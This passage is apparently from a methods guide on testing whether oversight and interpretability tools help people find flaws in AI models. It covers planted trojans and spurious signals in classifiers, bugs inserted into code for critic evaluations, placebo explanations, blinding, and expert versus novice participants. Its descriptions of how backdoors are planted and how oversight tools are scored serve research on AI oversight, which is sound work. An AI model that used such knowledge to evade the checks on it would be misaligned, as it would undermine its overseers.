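Suppose a model estimates the age group of children from X-rays of their hands, and researchers have added a hospital tag to all the training images of children before puberty. They test the model on 250 images without the tag. It places 50 of them in the pre-puberty group, so the researchers set those aside. They add the tag to the other 200, and the model moves 184 of them to the pre-puberty group. The score is 184/200 = 0.92, and the model counts as flawed. A second model, trained on the original images, also places 50 of the 250 in the pre-puberty group at first, but moves only 9 of the other 200 when the tag is added. It scores 0.045. If the researchers had included the first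 50, the second model would have scored 59/250, or about 0.24, even though the tag rarely changes its prediction.

Not every planted flaw is this strong. Casper and colleagues report that their patches triggered the intended wrong answer 92 to 98 percent of the time and their style changes 82 to 100 percent, but their everyday objects only 31 to 43 percent. The fork failed in about seven pictures out of ten, so a participant who looks at a few pictures with forks could reasonably conclude that the model ignores them, but researchers would score this as a miss. Everyday objects are probably the most realistic of the three types, so researchers may have to accept weaker flaws to get realism. If so, they should report the strength of each flaw next to its detection rate.

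### Proving that the clean version lacks it

Clean items need checking as carefully as flawed ones. Adebayo and colleagues call a model normal only if its spurious score is below 0.1 for every signal and every class. With three signals and five classes (age groups), the X-ray model has to pass 15 tests. A model that scores between 0.1 and 0.85 fits neither the normal nor the flawed definition. Leaving such models out gives a clear answer key but removes the borderline cases that a real auditor would sometimes face.

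Sixt and colleagues used one model and asked participants which of five attributes affected its answers. The attributes that the model ignored served as clean items. To identify these, the researchers redrew the same picture with one attribute changed and recorded how the model's answer changed. The table gives the share of changes that switched the answer from one animal to the other. It also gives R², the share of the variation in the model's score that a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains.

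| Attribute | Answer switched | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Bend | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.01 |

Changing the shape switched the model's answer barely more often than changing the bend did, although the researchers had planted a correlation with shape and none with bend. But shape had a higher R², because changes in shape tended to push the answer in a consistent direction, while changes in bend pushed it at random. Counting shape as relevant and bend as irrelevant is therefore defensible, but the evidence for shape is much weaker than for colour, and a participant who called shape irrelevant was not far wrong.

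Researchers also need to choose carefully which inputs they show participants. Idahl and colleagues criticise studies that show only inputs affected by the flaw, because choosing those inputs requires already knowing the flaw. With the "movie" decoy, someone who looks at 20 random sentences has at best a 49 percent chance of seeing one that contains the word (1 − 0.967²⁰ ≈ 0.49). A tool that works only on affected sentences will therefore look much better if the experimenter selects those sentences for participants.

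### Planting bugs in written code

When the task is to review a model's output, researchers can plant a flaw by editing the output. For the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. After adding each bug, the contractor described it as if they had just caught it in a code review. With these descriptions as an answer key, raters could later check whether a review mentioned a particular bug. They agreed with each other far more on this than on whether a review was thorough or had trivial complaints.

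Contractors also had to check that their bugs weren't too easy to find by running an AI critic on the altered code three times. The critic was supposed to miss the bug at least once. This rule removes most of the obvious bugs, but not all. A bug that the critic catches 90 percent of the time has a 27 percent chance of being missed at least once in three tries (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27), compared with 88 percent for a bug that it catches half the time. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce the rule strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The rule also selects bugs that AI critics tend to miss, so a similar critic will probably do somewhat worse on them than on unfiltered bugs.

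The researchers trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, to check whether the editing had left traces. Small classifiers did poorly, which suggests that the editing left no simple giveaway, such as a change in formatting. Larger ones did better, but they may have been detecting the bugs themselves rather than traces of the editing.

The study also used bugs that contractors had caught during ordinary work on ChatGPT's training data. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find, but they did not come from the mix of mistakes that the model makes by itself. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites earlier research that found ten patterns of bugs in model-written code that differ from those in human-written code, so a person who invents bugs may well produce the wrong kinds. The bugs from ordinary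 work are not a fair sample either, because a set of caught bugs leaves out whatever reviewers usually miss. Using both sets, as McAleese and colleagues did, is better than relying on one. They also suggest training models to insert the bugs, which might produce more typical mistakes.

Certifying that code is clean is harder than certifying that a classifier is, because researchers know which flaws they added to the code but not which ones it already had. One reviewer's approval isn't enough. When contractors reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless but CriticGPT had flagged, they found a substantial problem in 24 percent of them. In a detection study, researchers who overlook a real bug will score a participant's correct report of it as a false alarm. Using short programs with thorough automatic tests reduces this risk, as does having several experts check each clean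 item beforehand.

### Trying out the difficulty

Researchers first test whether people can find the flaw without the tool, and adjust the flaw until some find it and many don't. If 95 percent of people find it unaided, a tool can add at most five percentage points. If nobody can find it even with help, a good tool and a useless one will get the same result.

Schuessler and colleagues showed 30 people a large grid of Two4Two pictures, sorted by how confident the model was in its answer. The researchers had planted correlations with colour and rotation. 43 percent of the participants identified the colour correlation, and 47 percent identified the rotation correlation. Most also rejected two patterns that the model didn't use.

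Sixt and colleagues ran more than ten pilots before settling on their design. They then registered in advance a separate study with 50 people to test whether at least one of their two planted correlations was hard to find by looking at the sorted pictures. Of the 43 people whose answers they kept, 49 percent correctly called colour relevant. The question had only two possible answers, so people who guessed would also have been right about half the time. But only 14 percent called the background relevant, so participants weren't just guessing, and some of them had noticed the colour. There was clearly room for a tool to help. The whole project, including the pilots, the main study and software licences, cost about £5,000, which is modest for a study with human participants.

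### Keeping people blind

Participants shouldn't know which items are flawed or what the flaw is, but the instructions can easily reveal this. One example in a tutorial is enough to do so, because people who have practised on a model that relies on the background will check the background. Sixt and colleagues trained their participants with Two4Two pictures that had different correlations from those in the study, and barred anyone who had taken part in an earlier round. But their questions named the five attributes, which was a large hint, because judging whether colour matters is much easier than thinking of colour in the first place.

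Adebayo and colleagues measured the effect of such hints in 2022. They randomly divided 200 people into a group that knew which spurious signals might be present and a group that didn't. The only participants who clearly rejected a flawed model were in the first group and used one particular tool. A study that names the possible flaws tests whether a tool can confirm a suspicion. That is useful to know, but auditors often start without a suspicion.

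Opinions about AI can also affect how people search. For *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers inserted faults into four short Python files and marked some passages as AI-generated. Other participants saw each marked passage without the label, so the code was the same in both conditions. The researchers credited the AI-labeled code to a made-up product, CodeForgeAI, so that experience with real tools wouldn't influence participants.

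Staff need blinding as well. Someone marking written answers may give a vague remark about "the background" the benefit of the doubt if they know who had the tool. In the CriticGPT study, raters didn't know whether a person or a model had written each review. Nobody rated their own reviews in the final evaluation, which was sensible because contractors who compared AI reviews with their own descriptions of a bug had tended to rate their own work too highly.

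Toolmakers can tune a tool to known flaws, even unintentionally. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a contest based on the 12 trojans from Casper and colleagues. Entrants knew those 12, so the organisers planted four more with secret triggers and challenged entrants to find the triggers by any means.

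## What should the tool be compared with?

A tool's uplift depends on what the comparison group has to work with. Suppose reviewers with an AI critic catch 60 percent of the bugs planted in a set of programs, and the researchers also run the comparisons below. The figures are invented, and false alarms are equally common in every row.

| Comparison | Bugs caught | The doubt it addresses |
|---|---|---|
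| No tool | 40% | People would have caught the bugs anyway |
| Placebo critic | 46% | The comments help only by raising people's expectations or effort |
| No tool, but extra time | 50% | The comments help only by keeping people on the task for longer |
| Existing tool, such as a program that scans code for common errors | 55% | A tool the company already owns would do nearly as well |
| The critic alone, with no reviewer | 65% | The reviewers add nothing to the critic |
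| Ideal tool that points to each bug in plain words | 90% | People couldn't make use of even a perfect critic |

The tool adds 20 points compared with no tool, but only 10 when the group without it gets as much time. For a company that already has the scanner, it adds only five. The critic alone does better than reviewers using it, so the reviewers must be overlooking or rejecting some of its correct comments.

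The control group should do the same task as the other groups, but without the tool. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gave participants eight science and mathematics problems with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. The control group saw just the questions and answers, while the other groups also saw additional material. If the control group had seen only the questions, its members would have been solving problems instead of checking answers, and the study would have compared two different tasks.

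The extra time a tool takes is easy to overlook. Reading a critique or studying a heat map takes a while, and people who spend longer on an item may notice more in it regardless of what the tool shows. The husky study had this problem because its students saw the explanations when they looked at the photographs a second time. Researchers can set one time limit for everyone, which tests whether reading the tool's output is a better use of a reviewer's time than more searching. Or they can let people with the tool take as long as they like, then give the control group the same amount of time. If they do neither, they should at least report how long each group took.

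A comparison with an existing tool shows which of the two is better, but both could be useless. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared their new display of an agent's actions with a copy of the original display, so their experiment can't show whether either is better than no display.

### From a photocopier to the placebo explanation

Researchers who study explanations borrowed their placebo from social psychology. For *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) ran an experiment on 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a university in New York. An experimenter asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies"), and some also heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the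 other person.

| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but made no difference for large ones. Popular accounts usually leave out the result for large favours. The result for small favours is weak evidence, because the gap between 60 and 93 percent is a difference of only five people. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that this 33-point gap has a standard error of 14 percentage points, and calls the experiment too noisy to be useful. He also cites similar experiments from 1985, with somewhat different wording, that did not reproduce the result. The photocopier experiment gave later researchers a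 good method, but it doesn't establish that empty reasons persuade people.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) used the same three conditions with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, ten in each group, planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third read about calorie calculations and how certain the system was. On most of the questions about trust, the typical rating was higher in both groups with explanations than in the group without.

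The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four of the ten people with empty explanations did, as did four of the ten with real ones. An empty explanation may therefore lead people to follow a recommendation that goes against what they know. But with groups this small, a gap of four to zero in either direction would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time, and Eiband and colleagues only describe their results without testing them for significance. Their advice to use a placebo explanation as a baseline doesn't depend on these numbers, because without one nobody can tell whether an effect comes from an explanation's content or its mere presence.

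Explanations don't always raise trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports an experiment in which no kind of explanation increased the trust people reported, and explanations lowered it for the most accurate classifier. Researchers therefore have to measure the placebo effect in each study rather than subtract a standard amount from their results.

Believing that an AI is helping can have effects of its own. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two word-puzzle experiments, with 369 and 100 people, in which some participants believed that an AI was adapting the puzzles to them, although no AI was involved. They expected to do better, and participants with higher expectations tended to solve more puzzles. That correlation may partly reflect skill, since people who are good at puzzles have reason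 to expect success. In a later study of a sham AI, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), participants expected to do better with it even when the researchers had described it negatively, so modest wording in the instructions is unlikely to cancel these expectations. A placebo group accounts for them by giving the control participants the same expectations as everyone else.

### Placebos in tests of performance

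Other placebo studies measure what people can do rather than how much they trust a system. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) reused the husky and wolf task. They trained a classifier to rely on the background and recruited 242 people online, about 30 for each of eight conditions. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures, and repeated this twice. They saw explanations only while studying. The classifier was wrong about half of the pictures, so being able to tell a wolf from a husky didn't help participants predict its answers.

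One group studied heat maps that a program had computed from the picture alone, without using the classifier, to mark whatever tends to catch the eye. The table compares this group with a group that had no explanations and a group that had Grad-CAM, an established heat map method that uses the classifier's internal workings.

| Correct predictions | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
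| No explanation | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Unrelated heat map | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

The unrelated heat maps didn't help, so Grad-CAM's lead of about 20 points must come from what its maps showed about the classifier, not just from getting people to look harder. This is good evidence that an explanation can give people useful information about a planted flaw, although predicting a classifier's answers is not the same as judging that it is flawed.

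Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their results support this only weakly. With about 30 people in each group giving seven answers each, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about five points. People shown unrelated maps scored between 1.5 and 5.2 points lower than people shown no explanation. In a second task, with two families of leaves, they scored one or two points higher. In a third, with two species of fox, they scored ten points lower in the last round, but the differences among the eight conditions as a whole were not significant.

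The same experiment shows why it matters which existing tool a new one is compared with. By the third round with the huskies, the six real heat map methods scored between 67.9 and 84.1 percent. A new method that scored 75 percent would have been 12 points better than no tool and nine points worse than Grad-CAM. The best existing method also depends on the task. Saliency, the simplest, was among the weakest with the huskies but among the best with the leaves.

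Two experiments from the University of Tulsa, reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), used empty text instead of irrelevant pictures. Online workers practised two chess tactics with an AI assistant that recommended moves. One group got no explanations. The others got either empty explanations ("This move is the most advantageous") or useful ones ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). Everyone then solved new puzzles without help, with higher scores for using fewer moves and less time.

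The average test score was 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.102 after empty ones and 0.110 after none. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. Satisfaction with the assistant didn't differ significantly between the three groups, so a satisfaction questionnaire would not have shown the benefit. During practice, the group with empty explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none, but it didn't score higher in the test.

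These results have weaknesses. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. This could have distorted the comparison if the explanations affected how many people did badly. The rest of the screen also blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, and Shymanski and colleagues suspect that this annoyance lowered satisfaction in the two groups that received explanations.

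*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes the same team's second experiment, which was larger and cleaner. In it, 189 people chose the best ages for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the public pension. After practice with useful explanations, they were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 after empty explanations (the placebo) and 2.87 after none. People were equally satisfied with the assistant whether its explanations were useful or empty. A further test showed that the averages for the placebo and for no explanation were equivalent to within half a year, so this placebo was close to harmless. Even so, researchers with only a placebo group would have reported that useful explanations reduced the average error by 0.53 years. Compared with no explanation, the reduction was only 0.35 years and not quite significant.

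*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used real explanations as a placebo. A simple model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and language models wrote short texts explaining each of 60 forecasts. Judges estimated how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges. For the placebo, the researchers paired each forecast with the text written for a different one. The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both since superseded, rather than people.

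| | No text | Real text | Placebo text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct range | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

Accuracy with real and placebo text differed by five correct answers out of 240. That difference is well within the noise, because accuracy in another experiment in the same paper, with the same task and information, was 41.7 percent without text and 39.2 percent with the real text. Confidence rose clearly with the real text, and its rise with the placebo was borderline significant (p = 0.051). Without the placebo for comparison, the rise with the real text would have looked like a response to its content.

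Lukassen and colleagues also ran a detection test, in which they tampered with the model's inputs and asked the judges which forecasts were unreliable. The judges flagged 30 percent of the unreliable forecasts when they saw no text and 15 percent when they saw text explaining the forecasts. The test had no placebo condition, so it can't show whether the judges were reassured by what the texts said or by having a text at all. It also doesn't show whether people would react the same way.

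### How to build a placebo AI critic

Researchers can also make a placebo AI critic by swapping texts between items. A study of code review could do this as follows.

1. Run the real critic on every program in the study, flawed and clean, and keep its comments.
2. Shuffle the critiques among similar programs, ideally different answers to the same programming question. Repeat the shuffle until no program has its own critique. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a derangement. Checking is necessary because a single random shuffle of 20 critiques leaves at least one in its original place about 63 percent of the time.
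3. Let critiques cross between flawed and clean programs. A critic may write longer or sterner comments about flawed code. If flawed programs exchange critiques only with each other, the length and tone will still give them away.
4. Compare each critique with the answer key for its new program. Two programs can share a bug, and a critique that happens to describe the planted flaw is no longer a placebo.
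5. Adjust line numbers and variable names, and try the result on a few people. A comment about a variable that doesn't appear in the program will expose the trick at once.

Lukassen and colleagues found the last step easier, because all their forecasts used the same nine inputs and a text written about one week also sounded plausible for another.

The main difficulty with this recipe is that a critique written for one program is usually false of another. A reviewer who believes it will look for a bug that isn't there, and may flag a clean program or run out of time before reaching the real flaw. Suppose reviewers catch 40 percent of bugs unaided, 30 percent with the swapped critiques and 45 percent with the real critic. The uplift is 15 points over the placebo but only five over no tool, because the placebo lowered the catch rate by ten points.

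Misleading material can also reduce people's trust in an AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) describes an experiment on guessing whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI's predictions when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. Shymanski and colleagues generally reject false or random explanations as a baseline for evaluation.

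The tool can also be compared with a critic whose comments are true but generic, such as a reminder to check that the function handles unusual inputs. These comments don't send reviewers after imaginary bugs. But reviewers will soon notice that the comments are all alike, and a good reminder may work as a checklist and help them find bugs. That help is real, but it doesn't come from the critic's analysis of the program, and a company could get it for the cost of printing a checklist.

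Neither placebo is neutral, so a study that can run three groups should have the real tool, a placebo and no tool. If people do about as well with the placebo as with no tool, the placebo is probably harmless and the comparison with it is fair. If they do clearly worse with the placebo, the study should report the uplift over no tool. A study with only two groups should normally drop the placebo, because a buyer chooses between having the tool and not having it.

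Researchers can make placebo heat maps by resetting a model's parameters before drawing the maps. With some methods, these maps look authentic but contain nothing that the model has learned.

### When even an ideal tool doesn't help

If a tool doesn't help people find flaws, it may be inaccurate, or people may be unable to use that kind of display at all. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by also testing an ideal tool. Because they know the right answers, they can make a display that gives the answer away in the same format as the real tool's output, and see how well people do with it.

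Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, did this with heat maps. Participants compared two classifiers that were supposed to detect trains and buses, one of which had learned from mislabelled pictures and mostly detected cars. They had to say which was more likely to be right about a picture, and which they would deploy in various situations. The researchers drew the ideal maps by simple rules, so that the difference between the two classifiers' maps always indicated the right answer.

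People with the ideal maps were right 75.6 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for people without any maps, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.25). In a second task, people judged whether blurring part of a picture would change a classifier's answer. Those with the ideal maps were right 68.1 percent of the time and those without maps 56.9 percent, which was also not a significant difference.

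The study was too small to show that heat maps can't help. It had 43 participants spread over seven conditions, so each of these percentages comes from about six people. In the first task, the scores of 75.6 and 67.8 percent correspond to 68 and 61 correct answers out of 90. Because the researchers made several comparisons, they set a strict threshold for significance, and the ideal maps would have needed a lead of more than 16 points to pass it. The study would probably have missed an uplift of ten points, which would make a tool well worth having.

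It is more telling that people got 24 percent of answers wrong with the solution in front of them. Im and colleagues report that participants read the ideal maps in widely different ways, despite the simple rules behind them. The maps did help people describe the classifiers. About 42 percent of those with ideal maps mentioned that one classifier mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with 17 percent of those without maps. But the maps did not much improve people's decisions about individual pictures.

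An ideal AI critic is easy to simulate, because whoever plants a bug can also describe it. Showing reviewers descriptions like those from the CriticGPT study, in the critic's usual format, would give a realistic upper limit on the share of bugs they could catch with the critic's help. If reviewers with perfect comments caught only 70 percent of the bugs, more accurate comments could not raise the rate above that, and the developers would do better to work on how the critic presents its comments.

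### Participants who want to please

People in experiments often pick up on cues about what the researchers hope to find, which psychologists call demand characteristics, and try to provide it. *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured the effect of these cues in 450 short interviews with rickshaw drivers and university students in Bangalore. In the first experiment, an interviewer played the same video on two identical phones and mentioned that one of them used "my new player". Participants were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's phone, and five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator. In a second experiment, participants who spoke to the foreign interviewer through a translator preferred her video even though it was visibly worse.

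People may prefer a tool just because it is called "new", even without any personal connection. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots that differed only in appearance and in a label, "old" or "new". Up to 77 percent preferred the one labelled "new". Performance changed much less, but people still missed their targets 9.7 percent less often with the "new" mouse.

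A detection test is safer than asking people which tool they prefer, because people can't find a bug just to be polite. But they can still search harder when they think they are using the author's tool, or flag more items because they assume the tool is meant to find things. The extra flags would raise both the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

Blinding reduces this by hiding which version the researchers favour. It needs a placebo or a rival tool, since people with no tool know they have none. Both versions should have the same name and look, and the instructions shouldn't call either of them new. Someone other than the tool's author should run the sessions from a fixed script. Dell and colleagues created their own baseline by removing the phrases that linked the interviewer to one of the videos. Blinding is hardest when each participant uses both versions, because people who see them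 side by side can often guess which is the invention.

The person running the session should not know the hypothesis either. In the photocopier experiment, a woman who didn't know the hypothesis ran half of the sessions, and a man who knew it ran the rest. More people agreed to her requests than to his, but we can't tell from this design whether that was because of what the experimenters knew or who they were.

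Dell and colleagues doubt that researchers can eliminate demand characteristics, because participants will guess the purpose of a study whatever they are told. They recommend measuring the problem, for instance by asking participants afterwards what they thought the study was about. In a placebo-controlled study, researchers can also ask participants which version of the tool they think they had. If most of the placebo group answers correctly, the blinding has failed, and part of the uplift may come from people who knew their tool was fake and stopped trying.

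## Should the participants be experts or novices?

Many oversight tools are meant for experts, but experts are scarce. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested experts and novices on the same job, spotting defective circuit boards with an AI's help. The experts were all 56 workers available on one shift at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. The novices were 861 people recruited in three days, for at most $8 each, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. With so many novices, the researchers could add a group that worked without AI, which the factory experiment lacked.

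The drawback of testing novices is that the results may not apply to experts, for whom the tool may even have the opposite effect. Suppose an AI critic raises novices' hit rate from 20 to 40 percent by pointing out bugs they would have missed. Experienced reviewers catch 70 percent of bugs unaided but only 60 percent with the critic, because they stop reading closely once they have dealt with its comments. A study of novices alone could lead people to give the critic to experts, even though it makes them worse at finding bugs. A study that mixed the two groups equally and reported only the average would show a gain of five percentage points, even though novices gained 20 and experts lost 10.

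Conversely, a radiologist may see at once that a red patch on the corner of an X-ray is a sign of something wrong, while the patch means little to someone who doesn't know where pneumonia appears.

There is some evidence that novices gain more from explanations, and some that experts do. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people who said they couldn't solve a problem were much better at judging the AI's answer with an explanation than without one, while people who knew the solution needed less help. But the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) concludes that experts usually gain more from explanations than novices. It cites a study in which people new to AI gained less but were more likely to feel satisfied. One reason for the apparent conflict is that "expert" can mean someone who knows the subject or someone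 who knows AI.

### Knowledge of the subject, of machine learning and of the tool

In the example of the pneumonia model that relies on a letter in the corner, a reviewer could draw on three bodies of knowledge.

| Knowledge of | What it adds | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | Pneumonia shows in the lungs, so a letter in the corner can't be evidence of it | Have people diagnose ten X-rays without AI |
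| Machine learning | A model can score 95 percent by using a marker that other hospitals don't print | Ask why an accurate model might fail at a new hospital |
| The tool | What the colours on the heat map stand for, and which patches are usually noise | Have people read a heat map whose meaning is known |

A study should report participants' knowledge of the subject separately from their knowledge of AI tools, because a radiologist may never have used a heat map and a data scientist may never have looked at an X-ray.

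### Data scientists who misread the charts

People who know machine learning may still misread a tool's output. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input, each of which can be drawn as a curve. The researchers built in six common problems, collected from interviews with other data scientists.

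| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Changed the age of 10 percent of high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted working hours into broad bands | 3 of 11 |
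| Outdated data | Asked whether the model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model from 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Noticing the last two problems required little more than general knowledge of machine learning. Participants noticed the other four, which were changes to the data, only 11 times out of a possible 44. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the artificial spike at age 38, couldn't explain it, and still concluded that it "makes sense". Some trusted the tools for being popular and publicly available.

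Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model ready for deployment. Everyone had access to a tutorial, but only 5.6 percent could accurately say what the scores on the chart for a single prediction represented, and only 1.9 percent could do so for the other two types of chart. About half didn't understand the scores at all, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers.

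People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But experience correlated only weakly with confidence in the model (−0.27), accounting for about 7 percent of the variation. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in age, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts.

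Neither part of the research had a group without a tool, so the research can't show whether the tools helped. The models were also far simpler than today's language models. But the research does show that researchers can't assume data scientists understand a chart, even one from a widely used tool.

### Experts who search in their own way

Experts may also decline to use a tool as its makers intended. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine learning practitioners an hour with a flawed, now dated classifier for ten bird species. One flaw was that it relied on cacti to identify gila woodpeckers, because every gila woodpecker in its training photographs appeared with a cactus and no other bird did. Participants had several explanation tools, including heat maps and ranked lists of the features the classifier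 used.

Six participants had built at most one image model, five had less than four years' experience with such models, and seven had more. People with experience generally found more bugs. Beginners who found one or none didn't know where to start. But three of the seven most experienced people also found one or none, because they didn't want to search for bugs by looking at the classifier's features. Most of the seven also stuck to the heat maps they already knew, while people with less experience tried more of the tools.

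Balayn and colleagues left those three experts out of their plots of the results, which makes the experienced group look better than it was. A tool doesn't help experts who won't use it, so the three experts' refusal is part of the result. The study did control well for knowledge of birds. None of the participants knew much about birds, and all of them could consult a page listing the features an expert would look for in each species, so the differences between the groups probably reflect their experience with image models.

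Adding a few experts to a group of novices isn't enough to show reliably whether the two groups differ. *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool for auditing image generators with 20 students and four expert auditors. The tool shows a diagram of the objects in a set of images and uses a language model to suggest what to check next. Participants spent 15 minutes with each of three versions, always starting with the plainest and ending with the full tool. The study found no significant difference between students and experts in where they got their ideas, though one expert relied heavily on looking at the images. With only four experts, it could have missed all but a very large difference.

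The image generator had no planted flaws either, so nobody could measure what share of its problems each group found. Huang and colleagues counted bookmarks as a stand-in for insights. Bookmarks fell from 1.2 per prompt with the plainest version to 0.8 with the full tool, perhaps because people had run out of new things to bookmark by the third session. The four experts could give informed opinions of the tool, but we can't tell from their results whether it helps experts more or less than students.

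### Overseers who did the grading themselves

Someone who knows a job well may start doing it themselves instead of overseeing the AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops with 12 people who had grading experience in psychology or computer science. Each participant received 82 answers to test questions, the points an AI had given each answer, and a sample solution. The researchers told participants that university rules required a person to check the AI's grading for possible errors, and gave them 20 minutes.

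Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. They had less than 15 seconds per answer, so they couldn't finish, and they later described the approach as inefficient. One explained that the layout of the answers brought back old grading habits. Others were unsure what they were responsible for, or felt a human should assess every student. They also knew little about the AI, so they had no good way to decide which answers to check first.

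When the groups designed their own interfaces, they added ways to sort the answers, for instance by the AI's confidence or by how close a student was to failing. Two groups removed the buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade, because those buttons encouraged people to check every answer. Another idea was to separate finding errors from correcting them.

Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many of the AI's errors people caught, so the workshops don't show that regrading works badly. Regrading may work very well for a small batch, because the grader forms an independent opinion. But in a test of an oversight tool, participants who redo the task may hardly look at the tool. The researchers would then be measuring how well participants grade, and could wrongly conclude that the tool is useless.

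Instructions should state what participants have to decide, whether they must check every item, and what size of error matters. "Find answers where the AI is at least two points off" is clearer than "oversee the grading". A practice round should cover choosing what to check as well as judging it. Researchers should also record when participants open the tool. If researchers need a verdict on every item to calculate hit and false alarm rates, they have to keep the accept and reject buttons and give participants enough time to judge every item.

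### When novices can stand in for experts

The circuit board experiments let us compare experts and novices directly. Everyone saw the same 200 pictures, 28 of which showed a defective board, along with the AI's score for each board. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heat map marking the suspected defect. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards people rejected and the share of good boards they approved.

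| | AI score only | AI score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| 48 factory workers | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| 288 crowd workers | 81.4% | 87.6% |

The heat maps added 7.7 points for the factory workers and 6.3 for the crowd workers, calculated from unrounded averages. The 1.4-point difference has a standard error of about 2.8, so the experts may have gained more than the novices, the same or somewhat less. A study of crowd workers alone would have estimated the factory workers' gain well but their performance poorly, because even with heat maps the crowd workers did no better than factory workers without them.

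This task suited novices unusually well. Each picture appeared next to a photograph of a faultless board, so people could find a defect by comparing the two. Senoner and colleagues point out that such a comparison would hardly be possible with chest X-rays, because healthy chests can look very different from one another.

Only radiologists did the X-ray task, and the results were less encouraging for oversight. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 percent, mainly because the radiologists overruled the AI less often when it was right. When the AI was wrong, radiologists with heat maps overruled it 50.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.7 percent for those without. Among factory workers, heat maps had raised the rate of overruling the AI when it was wrong from 86.4 to 96.9 percent. The AI's published scores imply that it misread only five of the 50 X-rays, so the drop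 among radiologists may be due to chance or to those particular images. Still, a tool can raise experts' overall accuracy without helping them catch more of the AI's mistakes.

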